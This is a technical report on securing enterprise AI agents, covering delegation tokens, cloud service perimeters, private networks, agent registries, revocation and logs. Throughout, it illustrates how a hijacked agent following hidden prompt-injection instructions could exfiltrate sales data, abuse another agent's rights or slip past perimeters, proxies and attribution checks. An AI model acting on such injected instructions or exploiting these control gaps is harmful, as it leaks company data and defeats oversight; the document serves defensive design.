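Hemrajani writes in *What's new in IAM* that Google's Agent Gateway can apply rules to connections between agents as well as to agents' calls to tools. A company could let its reporting agent contact its mailing agent and block every other agent from doing so. When Google announced this at its Next '26 conference, the identity check at the gateway was in preview.

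Rules for separate connections can still combine to allow more access than anyone intended. Suppose the reporting agent may contact the mailing agent but not outside addresses, and the mailing agent may email anyone. If the mailing agent uses its own rights, a hijacked reporting agent can reach an outside address by asking the mailing agent to send the email. The gateway would allow both calls because a rule permits each one. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict the mailing agent or pass the reporting agent's limits along with the request.

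*Securing Multi-Agent Agentic AI Systems With Design Principles and Prioritization Framework*, written for AWS (Medgyessy, 2026), says that the security implications multiply when agents share context and delegate tasks. Like the Australian Signals Directorate, the paper warns that a break-in can spread between agents, and it calls for agents to authenticate to each other with certificates. Certificates would keep out an impostor but, like attestation, wouldn't detect prompt injection.

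According to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AgentCore Identity keeps delegation chains traceable, so a company can link an agent's actions to the user who started them. Like nested actor claims, this traceability mainly helps with investigation. Companies pass the user's identity to later services as claims only at the fourth of AWS's five maturity levels, so many that already give each agent its own role probably don't do this yet.

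The identities that AWS previewed in December 2026 should make the chain more precise. CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026) reports that CloudTrail automatically records each agent's actions. A sub-agent, an agent that another agent starts for part of a task, can have its own identity if the developer runs it in its own container. But two sub-agents inside the same program share the environment that AWS compares with its template, as 林 describes, so AWS probably can't tell them apart.

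In Entra, an agent can be both a caller and a service that other agents call. If the reporting and mailing agents have separate blueprints, they can repeat the on-behalf-of flow. The reporting agent gets a token that identifies the employee and is addressed to the mailing agent's blueprint, and the mailing agent exchanges it for an email token. Entra limits the email token to permissions approved for the mailing agent, which may include some that the reporting agent never had. Entra therefore limits each agent separately and does not narrow permissions from one agent to the next.

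The email token's client field can name only one agent, so it would name the mailing agent and not the reporting agent. An investigator would have to use the logs to connect the two exchanges. If both agents share a blueprint, the employee's original token already has the right audience for either one. Their host could exchange it directly for a token issued to the mailing agent, bypassing any narrower limits set for the reporting agent.

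### A central graph of delegations

Ibrahim and Li propose keeping delegations in a central graph instead of fixing them in a token. Their system starts with a company's existing permissions, such as "Alice may view this folder", and adds links that show which agents act for Alice. A link can expire, apply only under certain conditions, limit the number of further handovers or require approval from several people.

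In the paper's example, Alice delegates to an agent called Planner, which passes reading rights to DocReader and separate rights over a code repository to Copilot. DocReader opens a design document that contains a hidden instruction to release the repository's contents. The system refuses DocReader access to the repository because DocReader has only reading rights. However, if Copilot already has repository rights, DocReader could pass misleading text back to Planner, which might then ask Copilot to release the contents.

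Ibrahim and Li prove that adding agents to the graph doesn't change what people can access. They also prove that whenever the system lets an agent use a resource, three conditions hold:

- Some person has permission to use the resource.
- A valid chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

As stated, these conditions don't require that person to be the one the agent is currently working for. Suppose Alice and Bob both delegate to Planner, and only Bob may open a finance folder. Planner could meet all three conditions through Bob's delegation while working on Alice's request. To prevent this, the company could give each user a separate agent identity or tie each session to one person's delegation.

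The researchers tested the design on synthetic data modelled on shared folders and chat channels, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, even in the largest case. Checks took up to 2.2 times as long on average as in the same system without agents, because some checks in large graphs were much slower. The comparison may overstate the slowdown from the checks, since only the tests with agents included updates to the graph.

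Removing a link takes effect at the next check, whereas a token can keep working until it expires. But every agent must be able to reach the central system, and every action must pass through a checkpoint that consults it. This is easier to arrange inside one company than between the sales company and the drive company.

### Tokens that agents can only narrow

Other researchers put more of the limits into credentials. Zhou and Zhang describe SAGA as separating permission to contact an agent from permission for the requests that follow. For example, the reporting agent might be allowed to contact the mailing agent but not to have it email an outsider. AIP's signed credentials tie delegated authority to specific invocations, so a credential for sending this summary should not work for sending another file next week.

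CAPMAS selects permissions based on the meaning of the task and puts them in a Macaroon, a kind of token that researchers at Google introduced in 2014. Anyone who holds a Macaroon can add restrictions to it, but can't remove earlier ones. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and some text into a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. A Macaroon for the email service could work like this:

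1. The service has a secret key K. It calculates c₀ = HMAC(K, token ID) and gives the reporting agent the token ID and c₀.
2. The reporting agent adds the restriction "send only" and calculates c₁ = HMAC(c₀, "send only").
3. It gives the mailing agent the token ID, the restriction and c₁, but not c₀.
4. The mailing agent adds "only to Anna" and calculates c₂ = HMAC(c₁, "only to Anna").
5. The service receives the token ID, both restrictions and c₂. It repeats the calculations from K and accepts the token only if the final code matches and the request obeys both restrictions.

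The mailing agent can't remove "send only", because it would need c₀ to calculate a valid code without that restriction. An agent can narrow the token without contacting an authorization server. But anyone who copies a basic Macaroon can use it. Every service that checks one this way also needs the secret key, which makes the method harder to use between companies.

The mathematics also can't correct a poor choice of initial permissions. If a model interprets the employee's request too broadly and CAPMAS starts with permission to email anyone, later agents can't expand that permission, but they can use all of it.

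VERA covers how to withdraw authority from a graph of delegations. Suppose the employee and a manager have each authorized the mailing agent through a different reporting agent. If the company withdraws the employee's delegation, VERA keeps the mailing agent available because the manager's route to it is independent, which avoids stopping the manager's work unnecessarily. If both routes passed through the withdrawn link, the agent would lose access. The company still has to make sure that the mailing agent can't use the manager's remaining authority to finish the employee's task.

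### The missing standard for delegation chains

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a delegation chain trace authority back to the person who granted it. They say attenuation is hard to enforce because no widely deployed token format carries a complete chain that services can verify, and because services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions. For example, a server can't mechanically decide whether `files.read` at one company is narrower than `documents.view` at another.

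They say that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) and security industry guidance both identify the missing format as an obstacle to adoption. The NCCoE project's concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, doesn't propose one. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes identity and privilege abuse in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as ASI03. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the entry covers attacks on delegation chains and on roles that agents inherit. OWASP suggests ways to reduce the risks but doesn't define an identity protocol.

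In July, the IETF (2026) published a draft that applies existing OAuth and program-identity standards to AI agents. The draft is meant to identify gaps and guide later work, and it doesn't define a new protocol. The security considerations section still read "TODO Security" in the version that Otsuka and colleagues examined.

A company can already enforce attenuation when a single authorization server issues every token in the chain and checks each request against the previous token. If another company runs the mailing agent, its server may be unable to interpret the sales company's scopes and may issue a token that leaves out the reporting agent. The sales company would then be safer keeping the email credential behind its own gateway and letting the outside agent only draft the message.

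## Network perimeters around agents

An agent with every permission it needs can still send data to the wrong place. Suppose the company keeps the sales table in BigQuery, Google Cloud's data warehouse, and a hidden instruction makes the reporting agent copy it into an attacker's project. (A project is a container for a Google Cloud customer's resources.) *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails* (Bhangale, 2026) explains why two ordinary controls miss this. To a firewall, the copy looks like the normal encrypted traffic the agent sends to BigQuery every day. IAM, Google Cloud's permission system, allows the read because the agent has permission to read the table. The attacker can also give the agent permission to write to their project, so IAM allows the write too.

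A service perimeter is a boundary around cloud resources. It adds a check on the destination and blocks data from crossing the boundary even when the caller has permission.

### How a service perimeter works

Google Cloud's version is VPC Service Controls. VPC stands for virtual private cloud, a company's private network inside a cloud. An administrator chooses which projects go inside the perimeter and which services it protects, such as BigQuery and Cloud Storage. Programs and resources inside can exchange data freely, but Google Cloud refuses requests that cross the boundary unless a rule allows them. Ingress rules allow requests from outside to resources inside, and egress rules allow requests that involve resources outside.

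Google Cloud evaluates the perimeter separately from IAM, and a request has to pass both. If an administrator mistakenly makes the sales table readable by everyone, outsiders still can't read it, because no ingress rule admits them. The perimeter also blocks a stolen token used from an unauthorized network.

Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules* explains that "ingress" and "egress" refer to the direction of the request, not the data. An agent outside the perimeter that downloads a table from inside it needs only an ingress rule, even though the data flows out. Copying data from a project inside the perimeter to one outside requires an egress rule, wherever the agent runs.

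### A rule for the sales table

Suppose the sales table is in project 111, inside a perimeter that protects BigQuery and Cloud Storage, and the reporting agent runs in project 222, outside it. An ingress rule that lets the agent read the table might look like this:

```yaml
- ingressFrom:
    identities:
    - principal://agents.global.org-123456789012.system.id.goog/resources/aiplatform/projects/222/locations/europe-west1/reasoningEngines/reporting-agent
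    sources:
    - accessLevel: "*"
  ingressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: bigquery.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - permission: bigquery.jobs.create
      - permission: bigquery.tables.getData
    resources:
    - projects/111
  title: Reporting agent reads sales
```

The first half names the agent and, with the asterisk, accepts its requests from any network. The second half lets it start jobs and read table data in project 111. Jobs matter because BigQuery runs every query as one, and Google notes that the job and the data can be in different projects. The perimeter has no egress rule. If IAM would allow all four of the following requests, and project 999 belongs to the attacker, the results are:

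| The agent's request | Perimeter rules it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Query the table with a job in project 111 | Ingress | Allowed |
| Query the table with a job in project 999 | Ingress and egress | Refused |
| Copy the table to project 999 | Ingress and egress | Refused |
| Write rows it has already read to project 999 | None | Allowed |

The last request succeeds because the agent and project 999 are both outside the perimeter, so the request never crosses the boundary. The company can prevent this by moving project 222 inside the perimeter. The agent can then read the table without an ingress rule, but Google Cloud treats any request to project 999 as egress and refuses it. The ingress rule is still useful for agents that have to stay outside, but it only prevents direct copying.

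The asterisk is also looser than it needs to be. Google Cloud's *Custom access level specification* includes a condition, `request.auth.matchesNetworkProject(origin)`, that requires a call to come from a network belonging to the project that owns the agent's identity. If this condition replaced the asterisk, someone using the agent's identity from a network outside that project would fail the check.

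According to Google Cloud, a rule can apply to one agent, all agents with a certain attribute, or every agent in the organisation. The broader forms keep working when an agent gets a new identity after redeployment, but they also admit matching agents created later. The older setting `ANY_SERVICE_ACCOUNT` needs even more care because it accepts service accounts from any organisation.

Support for agent identities in these rules entered preview on March 16, 2026 and became generally available on June 29, according to Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls release notes*. Before enforcing a rule, a company can run the perimeter in dry-run mode, which logs the requests the perimeter would refuse but lets them through. Google Cloud recommends a dry run because one operation can trigger calls to other services that the administrator didn't think to list.

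### Conditions on MCP calls

Bhangale's June announcement also covers conditions on MCP calls. If the reporting agent reads the sales table through Google's MCP tools for BigQuery, an ingress rule can require the tool to be read-only. In Bhangale's example, an agent may read from the MCP server for Google Workspace, Google's office software, but not send email through it.

Google's descriptions of this feature list different conditions. Bhangale lists conditions on the tool's name, the MCP method and whether the tool is read-only. The specification lists whether the call comes through MCP, whether the tool is read-only, and the agent's OAuth client ID. The specification's conditions are enough for the Workspace example, because a tool that sends email isn't read-only. But they can't allow one tool that makes changes while refusing another from the same service. Google announced the conditions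 as available and doesn't label them a preview.

Administrators also can't write a rule that denies requests. Google Cloud admits any request that satisfies at least one ingress rule, so a read-only condition has no effect if an older rule admits the same agent unconditionally. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use in a VPC Service Controls perimeter* describes how to block all MCP calls with a rule that admits only calls made without MCP.

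None of these conditions apply to MCP servers outside Google Cloud, such as one run by the drive company. A company that uses such servers needs another control, such as Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, which can check the tool's name in each call.

### Agents hosted inside the perimeter

The third addition in June was integration with the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which includes Agent Runtime. When an administrator adds the platform to a perimeter's protected services, Google Cloud blocks calls to it from the public internet, so employees in the office need an exception. Agents deployed there afterwards also lose their default internet access, which matters more for defending against prompt injection than blocking incoming calls does. Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations* lists perimeter support for both the platform and Agent Runtime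 as generally available.

An agent's internet access depends on how the company deploys it. A Google forum guide, *Vertex AI Agent Engine Networking Overview*, which uses an earlier name for Agent Runtime, compares three arrangements:

| Deployment | Public internet | Company's private network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Open | No access |
| Inside a perimeter | Blocked | No access by default |
| With a private network interface | Only through the company's proxy | Access |

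A company can combine the last two, so that the perimeter covers Google's services and the proxy covers everything else.

If a developer deploys the reporting agent before the project joins the perimeter, Google Cloud doesn't secure the agent, which keeps its access to the public internet. The company then has to redeploy the agent and, if the agent's identity changes, update any ingress rule that names the old identity.

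A perimeter has drawbacks too. The platform's request and response logging isn't available inside one, which would make it harder to investigate a hijacked agent. Google also turns off a feature that lets models fetch live web pages, because an agent can send data out while appearing only to read. For example, a request for `https://outside.example/?q3=4200000` gives the quarter's sales total to whoever runs that site.

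Bhangale says that VPC Service Controls stops a hijacked agent from sending data to an outside webhook, an address that accepts automated messages. This is true if the agent is correctly deployed on Agent Runtime inside a perimeter, but perimeters in general don't block third-party APIs or services on the internet, according to Google Cloud's overview. An agent on an ordinary virtual machine can reach the webhook unless a firewall or proxy stops it.

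### Private networks and endpoints on AWS

On AWS, companies build a similar boundary for AgentCore from several features. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, Browser, and Code Interpreter add support for VPC* (2025) announced two of them in September 2025. The first lets an agent on AgentCore connect to the company's private network. The second lets programs in that network call AgentCore through AWS PrivateLink, which avoids the public internet.

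Developers might still deploy an agent without the private network, so in January 2026 AWS added two condition keys, which are facts about a request that an IAM policy can test. `bedrock-agentcore:Subnets` lets a company restrict agents to approved subnets, which are sections of its network with their own routes. `bedrock-agentcore:SecurityGroups` lets it restrict them to approved security groups, which are sets of firewall rules attached to a program's connection. With both keys in a policy, AWS refuses to deploy the reporting agent with any other subnets or security groups.

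These keys control which network an agent joins, but not where its traffic goes. If the approved subnet has an open route to the internet and its security group allows all outgoing traffic, a hidden instruction can still make the agent send the sales figures to any website.

A key added in March, `aws:VpceOrgID`, lets a company restrict inbound calls to an agent to private endpoints that its own organisation owns. With this restriction, someone who steals an employee's token can't call the reporting agent from home. AWS considers the key essential for agents whose callers use OAuth tokens, because keys that check the caller's IAM identity don't apply to those calls. By then, PrivateLink covered all of AgentCore except the part of AgentCore Identity that administrators use to change its settings.

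In April, AWS added private egress from AgentCore's Runtime, Gateway and Identity services. Gateway can now call an MCP server that has no public address, and Identity can reach an identity provider inside a company's network. The feature adds a private route, but the company still has to close any public one itself. AWS released all these network features without a preview label.

Unlike a Google perimeter, AWS's private endpoints also don't automatically check who owns the destination. A private route to Amazon S3, AWS's file storage, can lead to another company's storage bucket as well as the sales company's. The sales company has to attach a policy that limits which buckets or accounts the endpoint can reach.

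AWS also runs MCP servers that let agents manage AWS resources. It has added IAM conditions that let a company apply stricter rules to calls made through these servers than to a developer's direct calls. When AWS described the conditions, it had yet to add support for private endpoints.

### A controlled route to outside services

The reporting agent can't do its job with no internet access at all, because the employee's drive belongs to another company. Google Cloud has published a private network design for systems in which one agent passes work to others. The network team controls routes and firewalls in a central project, while developers deploy agents in projects of their own and can't change the network. Agents can reach each other over private addresses. In this design, a request for the employee's file takes the following route:

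1. The reporting agent's request leaves Agent Runtime through a private interface and enters the company's network.
2. The firewall lets it continue to the proxy. The firewall's last rule denies everything that no earlier rule allows.
3. The proxy, Google's Secure Web Proxy, checks whether the company allows the drive's domain.
4. If the company has turned on TLS inspection, the proxy decrypts the request, checks its contents and encrypts it again.
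5. The proxy sends the request to the drive.

Step 4 works because the proxy presents the agent with a certificate for the drive's domain, signed by the company's own certificate authority. The agent must trust that authority, so the company has to install the authority's certificate wherever an agent runs. Without inspection, the proxy can check the domain but not the file or message inside the encrypted connection.

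The agent finds the proxy through an environment variable, which its code can ignore. Ignoring the variable doesn't help an attacker on Agent Runtime, because an agent with a private interface has no direct route to the internet. On other platforms, the firewall has to block the direct route.

Google's sample settings exempt its own APIs from the proxy, so the perimeter, not the proxy, has to stop the copy to project 999. The settings also exempt `run.app`, the domain where Cloud Run hosts programs for all its customers, including any that an attacker sets up. A company that copies the sample should check that its perimeter or firewall limits which of those programs its agents can reach.

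If the mailing agent runs on Cloud Run, Google Cloud's perimeter rules can restrict calls to it by the caller's network or device, but not by the caller's identity. The company can still use IAM to let the reporting agent call the mailing agent and refuse other agents.

Microsoft filters agents' web traffic with Global Secure Access, which routes the traffic through Microsoft's network and applies rules there. In November 2025, Microsoft previewed the service's web and AI gateway for agents built in Copilot Studio. An administrator turns on forwarding for an environment, a container for a group of agents and their connections. The gateway can then block the agents' calls to unwanted categories of website or known malicious addresses, and restrict the files they transfer. Like Google's proxy, it controls access to outside destinations, and it does not affect traffic that takes another route.

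### Data that leaves through an allowed destination

A list of allowed domains has to include the employee's drive, but an attacker can open an account with the same drive provider. If a hidden instruction gives the reporting agent an upload link to the attacker's account, the firewall and the proxy's domain check will both let the upload through. TLS inspection can help if the company can write a rule that recognises the employee's account in the decrypted request. Otherwise, it is safer to allow only downloads from the drive, or to restrict the agent to a tool that cannot upload.

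Email causes the same problem. The mailing agent must be able to reach the mail server, and a network rule can't block a summary to an outsider without also blocking one to Anna, because both go to that server. The gateway's rule on recipients is therefore still necessary.

Perimeters also have gaps within Google Cloud. For AlloyDB, one of Google's databases, a perimeter protects the administrative API but not direct connections to the database. If the sales table were in AlloyDB instead of BigQuery, the company would have to restrict those connections with network rules. Google Cloud also says that VPC Service Controls isn't designed to fully control metadata, such as the names of storage buckets. A hijacked agent that can create resources could perhaps leak a few figures by putting them in a resource's name, though stealing a whole table this way would be slow.

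A company may also leave important data outside every perimeter by mistake. In August 2026, Google previewed a tool that looks for sensitive services, such as BigQuery and Cloud Storage, that are in active use outside any perimeter.

### Agents on laptops and in other clouds

A Google Cloud perimeter treats a coding agent on an employee's laptop as an outside client. The company can refuse the agent's requests, or admit them only from the office network or a managed device. But if an ingress rule lets the agent download a file, the perimeter can't control what happens to the copy. The company needs software on the laptop to control the agent's next connection. Global Secure Access can filter web traffic from laptops that run its client, including a local agent's traffic if the company forwards it. This only helps on laptops the company manages, and the company may not know which of them run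 agents.

An agent on AWS that reads the sales table in BigQuery raises the same difficulty. Google Cloud's ingress rules can identify programs from other clouds by their SPIFFE IDs, a feature that became generally available on the same day as agent identities. A rule can then admit that one agent and nothing else from AWS. Once the agent has the rows, only the routes, firewalls and endpoint policies on the AWS side can stop it from sending them elsewhere.

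## Inventories, owners, revocation and logs

A company can name an agent in a perimeter or gateway rule only if it knows the agent exists. It also has to know who is responsible for each agent, how to switch it off and what it has done. Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud offer registries, which are central lists of agents, but removing an agent from a registry often does not stop it from running.

### Microsoft Agent 365 and its connections

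Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, became generally available on May 1, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft says customers had registered more than 50 million agents in it by November 17. It also says that agents built with Foundry, Copilot Studio or Agent Builder (a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot) join Agent 365 automatically, so the count doesn't show how many agents companies deliberately manage. Many may be small assistants that someone made once and forgot.

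Agents built elsewhere enter the registry through a connection to their platform. In the preview that Microsoft documented in June, the process worked like this:

1. An administrator creates an account on the other platform that can list and read its agents.
2. The administrator generates a long-lived key for that account and enters it in Agent 365.
3. Agent 365 tests the key and saves the connection.
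4. The administrator presses a button, and Agent 365 copies the agents' details into its registry.

Microsoft planned to add scheduled copying later. In the meantime, an agent created after a copy did not appear on the list until someone pressed the button again.

The key could also do much more than read a list. For Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft asked for permission to run and delete agents, so a thief with the key could have run a reporting agent to get the sales figures. For Google Cloud, Microsoft offered a choice between a full administrator role and a safer custom role that can only list, read and delete agents. In November, Microsoft previewed connections that need no stored key, for the platforms that support them. A company that connected a platform in the summer should delete the old key when it switches, because the key won't stop working by itself.

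The Bedrock permissions in the June version all begin with `bedrock:`, while AgentCore's begin with `bedrock-agentcore:`, so that version probably missed agents on AgentCore. Microsoft named AgentCore as a connected platform in November.

An inventory entry for a connected agent shows what the agent is, where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. On some platforms, the entry also shows what people asked the agent to do, which models, tools and other agents it called, and whether the agent succeeded.

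### What an Entra identity controls on another platform

Besides the platforms named earlier, the November preview gives Entra identities to connected agents on AgentCore, Databricks, SAP and ServiceNow. Microsoft says a company can then manage each agent's lifecycle, apply the Conditional Access rules supported for it, assess its risk and revoke its access.

Entra can revoke only access that depends on Entra's tokens. Microsoft connects a platform without changing its agents' code, so an agent that reads a table through an AWS role will keep using that role, and AWS won't ask Entra for permission. Suppose the reporting agent runs on AgentCore and an administrator disables its Entra identity:

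| What the agent uses | Who decides on access | Does disabling the Entra identity stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company folder in SharePoint, with an Entra token | Entra and SharePoint | Yes, once the current token expires |
| The sales table, with an AWS role | AWS | No |
| The employee's drive, with a token from AWS's vault | AWS and the drive company | No |

For the table and the drive, the Entra identity only records that the agent exists and who is responsible for it. An administrator has to go to AWS to cut off the agent's access to them.

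Microsoft says Agent 365 can act directly on the other platform where that platform supports it, starting with deletion. Deleting the agent stops it whatever credentials it holds, but may also remove settings that an investigator needs.

### The AWS and Google registries

AWS Agent Registry became generally available on August 31, 2026, according to AWS (2026). It lists agents, MCP servers, other tools and skills, which are packages of instructions and code that agents can load. AWS's launch post, reprinted by a Hong Kong college in HKU SPACE's *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, describes how a company uses it:

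1. A developer submits a record for the mailing agent, or the registry detects the agent and drafts a record.
2. A curator, such as someone from the security team, approves or rejects the record. The company can add its own automated checks to this step.
3. Other developers and their agents can now find the mailing agent by searching.
4. A developer who wants to use it gets its address from the registry and requests access through the company's usual process.
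5. The developer receives credentials and can call the agent.

The registry controls who can find an agent but not who can call it. The mailing agent keeps running even if the curator rejects it, and anyone with its address and valid credentials can still call it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusing access to unlisted agents. A company using this workflow would have to enforce that rule itself, for example at a gateway.

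According to AWS, automatic detection covers every account in a company's AWS organisation but finds only AgentCore runtimes and gateways, so it misses an agent on an ordinary virtual machine. It also works in one AWS Region at a time, and the registry launched in five Regions. In May, AWS counted 15 Regions with AgentCore Runtime. One was Paris, where the registry wasn't available at launch, so a reporting agent deployed there would have been missing from the list.

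The automatic records also need work before they are useful. Each is named after the account, Region and resource number rather than the developer's name for the agent. The registry labels everything on AgentCore Runtime as an agent, because it can't distinguish an agent from a separate MCP server, so a count of agents may be too high. The records leave out which clients and scopes each agent accepts, so an administrator can't use them to find out who may call it. If an account leaves the organisation, the registry removes its records, although the agents there may still be running.

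Google Cloud has a competing registry. daily.dev's *AWS launches Agent Registry in preview to govern AI agent sprawl*, a news aggregator's summary from the preview period, credits AWS's registry with two advantages: it lists agents wherever they run, and it supports both MCP and A2A. The first advantage is limited because AWS automatically detects only agents on its own platform. For an agent on Google Cloud, someone has to create the record or give the registry an address where it can read the agent's details. The comparison is also too old and too brief to settle which registry is better now. A company choosing between them could test which of its agents each one detects automatically.

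### Agents that nobody registered

On December 1, 2026, AWS announced a broader search tool, Continuum for agents. According to AiSeek's *AWS Opens a Gated Preview of Continuum for Agents Across Four Regions* (2026), it finds agents on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud without tags, registration or code changes, and reports their setup and permissions. It could therefore find the agent on a virtual machine that AWS Agent Registry misses. AWS is limiting access during the preview, and it isn't yet clear how many agents the tool misses.

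Tracking and controlling agents that run on laptops requires software on the laptop. Cloud Wars, a trade news site, describes a page in Agent 365 that lists agent activity on Windows devices. The page relies on Microsoft Defender, which detects security threats, and Intune, which manages company devices. In November, Microsoft announced further controls that can restrict a risky local agent without affecting the employee's own access. An agent on an employee's personal laptop without this software would probably not appear on the list.

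Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Foundry created agents in the company directory as ordinary service principals, so a rule for all agent identities doesn't cover those agents. Microsoft began moving Copilot Studio's older agents to agent identities automatically in September 2026, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

### Sponsors, idle agents and risk scores

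Microsoft says every agent in Entra needs a human sponsor. The sponsor can disable the agent, change its sponsors, or reversibly delete it, but only an owner or an administrator can re-enable it. This division is sensible because a sponsor who suspects a problem can act immediately, and someone else has to agree before the agent resumes work.

Microsoft's lifecycle workflows can automatically assign an agent a new sponsor when its current one leaves. The new sponsor may know nothing about the agent, however. Lifecycle policies, which are in preview, can address this by requiring sponsors to confirm periodically that the agent is still needed. A company can also set a minimum number of sponsors and decide what happens if nobody responds before a grace period ends.

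When an administrator turns on a separate preview policy for idle agents, Entra notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Suppose the reporting agent runs only on the first day of each quarter. After its July 1 run, Entra warns the owners on August 30 and disables the agent on September 29, two days before its next run. The administrator can avoid this by leaving quarterly agents out of the policy. The policy can't detect a forgotten agent that still sends a report every Monday to people who no longer read it.

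Risk scores are meant to catch active agents that behave suspiciously. Microsoft moved its continuously updated score to preview in November and shows it in Entra, Defender, the Microsoft 365 admin center and Purview, its data protection system. Sherweb, which sells and manages cloud services, offers a Conditional Access setting that blocks agent identities from all resources when Entra ID Protection rates their risk as high.

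Even that rule leaves a large gap, because Conditional Access rules for agent identities don't apply when the reporting agent uses the on-behalf-of flow. The token's subject is then the employee. If the agent's risk level is high, the rule could block the scheduled report that the agent produces under its own identity, but not a request the agent makes for an employee. To cover those requests, the company needs a rule that also applies to the employee.

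### Switching off the reporting agent

Suppose the reporting agent starts copying files it doesn't need, and an administrator wants to stop it at 10:00. Several controls that seem to turn an agent off leave it running. If the agent comes from Foundry, Microsoft says that blocking it in the Microsoft 365 admin center only removes it from Copilot Chat. If it is in the AWS registry, AWS says that marking its record as deprecated removes the record from search results and stops updates to it.

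Disabling the agent identity in Entra has a real effect, because the agent can no longer authenticate or receive new tokens, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. But this doesn't recall what the agent already has. If the agent runs on AgentCore and uses both Entra and AWS, the following can still work after 10:00:

| What remains | For how long | How to end it sooner |
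|---|---|---|
| An Entra access token issued at 09:59 | Until it expires, often about an hour | Block the agent at the service that accepts the token |
| The agent's AWS role | As long as the agent runs | Deny the role access or stop the runtime |
| Authentication tokens cached by AgentCore Runtime | Up to 30 minutes | Stop the runtime |
| A drive access token already in the agent's code | Until it expires | Revoke it at the drive |
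| The employee's refresh token in AWS's vault | Possibly months | Revoke it at the drive and deny the agent access to the credential |
| A token that the mailing agent obtained for this task | Until it expires | Block the mailing agent at the email service |
| The mailing agent's own access | No limit | Disable the mailing agent separately |

The 30-minute figure comes from AWS, which made AgentCore Runtime keep authentication tokens for their full lifetime to speed up repeated calls. AgentCore Gateway sessions last one hour by default and can last up to eight hours. An open session is less dangerous than a valid token because the gateway still checks the access token sent with each call.

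The mailing agent is easy to overlook. If the reporting agent gave it ten emails to send, disabling the reporting agent doesn't cancel them. With a central graph of delegations, the mailing agent could lose its authority to send them at the next check, but with ordinary tokens the administrator has to find and stop each agent involved. It makes sense to stop the running program before revoking its credentials, because it can keep passing work to other agents while it runs.

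If the administrator doesn't know which agents are affected, disabling the blueprint is faster and can stop all 40 reporting agents that share it. For a blueprint used by several companies, Entra offers "Disable in all tenants", which can also make agents at the other companies fail.

Microsoft describes three Conditional Access policies for stopping agents across a whole tenant:

- One blocks tokens for agent identities.
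- One blocks tokens for agents' user accounts.
- One blocks people from signing in to agents, which also prevents agents from acting for them.

A company that turns on only the first policy leaves the on-behalf-of route open. Microsoft recommends first running all three in report-only mode to see what they would break. The company should do this before an emergency, because report-only mode doesn't block anything. When agent identities are unavailable, some Microsoft products may switch to ordinary service principals, which lack the tracking and controls for agents. Trying to stop all agents this way could therefore make some of them harder to find.

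If the mailing agent has its own user account, deleting its agent identity doesn't delete that account, according to Microsoft. The account can't authenticate, but the directory doesn't show it as disabled, so an administrator has to find it and delete it by hand. Disabling only the user account is more dangerous. Rencore's *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365* warns that this turns off the agent's mailbox and presence in Teams, but the agent identity can still get tokens and use its application permissions.

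### Finding an agent in Microsoft's logs

An investigator may need three of Microsoft's logs to find out what the reporting agent did before 10:00. The sign-in log records authentication, the audit log records changes to the directory, and the Graph activity log records requests to Microsoft Graph.

In mid-2026, Microsoft's FAQ stated that neither the audit log nor the Graph activity log separated agents from other applications and users. But by September, according to Microsoft, audit log entries had an `agentType` field for both the principal that made a change and the object it changed. Any value except `notAgentic` means that an agent was involved. Sign-in records have a similar label.

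Microsoft's September instructions don't mention the Graph activity log, so investigators should assume that the older limitation still applies there. If that log shows someone listing thousands of files at 09:50, the investigator can identify the caller like this:

1. Check whether the log lists the caller as an application or a user.
2. Copy the identifier from the `appID` column for an application or the `UserID` column for a user.
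3. Find the same identifier in the sign-in log.
4. Read there whether it belongs to an agent, a person or an ordinary program.

An investigator who skips the last two steps could accuse the wrong person, because an agent with its own user account appears in the Graph log as a user. For an on-behalf-of request, the investigator should check both columns, because the token identifies both the employee and the agent.

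These logs record what the agent accessed but not why. The activity view in Agent 365 can help on platforms that support it. If the employee asked only for a summary and the agent then called a tool to create public links, the investigator has reason to look for a hidden instruction in the files the agent read.

AWS has a similar division between CloudTrail and AgentCore's traces, which follow the steps of an agent's run. Since April 2026, a company can view logs and traces from several AWS accounts in one monitoring account. This helps when one department runs the reporting agent and another runs the mailing agent, provided both accounts share their data.

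### Marking laptop agents in CloudTrail

On December 1, 2026, Steele published a working demonstration of the method described earlier for marking a coding agent's actions in CloudTrail. It works like this:

1. The agent runs an AWS command on an engineer's Mac, and the command asks a helper program for credentials.
2. The helper checks the environment variables for signs of an agent.
3. It connects to the company's identity provider using a private key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware. No other application can use this key.
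4. The identity provider issues a token that names the engineer, the agent and its session.
5. AWS exchanges the token for a role's credentials and copies the details into CloudTrail through trusted identity propagation.

The relevant part of the log entry might look like this:

```json
"onBehalfOf": {
  "subject": "engineer-207",
  "subjectType": "user"
},
"transactionContext": {
  "IdentityProvider": {
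    "agent": "amp",
    "agent_session": "T-4c81...",
    "device_serial": "K93X...",
    "agent_evidence": "env"
  }
}
```

Here, an engineer's coding agent, Amp, made the call. If Amp deleted a storage bucket, the company could use the session number to find the conversation that led to the deletion. The `agent_evidence` field records that the helper identified the agent from its environment variables.

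Steele's approach uses App Attest, an Apple feature available on Macs since macOS 27. App Attest lets a server verify that a request comes from an unmodified copy of a particular application, so an agent can't replace the helper with a fake one that always reports a human user. The helper also encrypts the credentials it stores, and the encryption depends on whether it detected an agent. This is meant to stop an agent from reusing credentials stored for the engineer.

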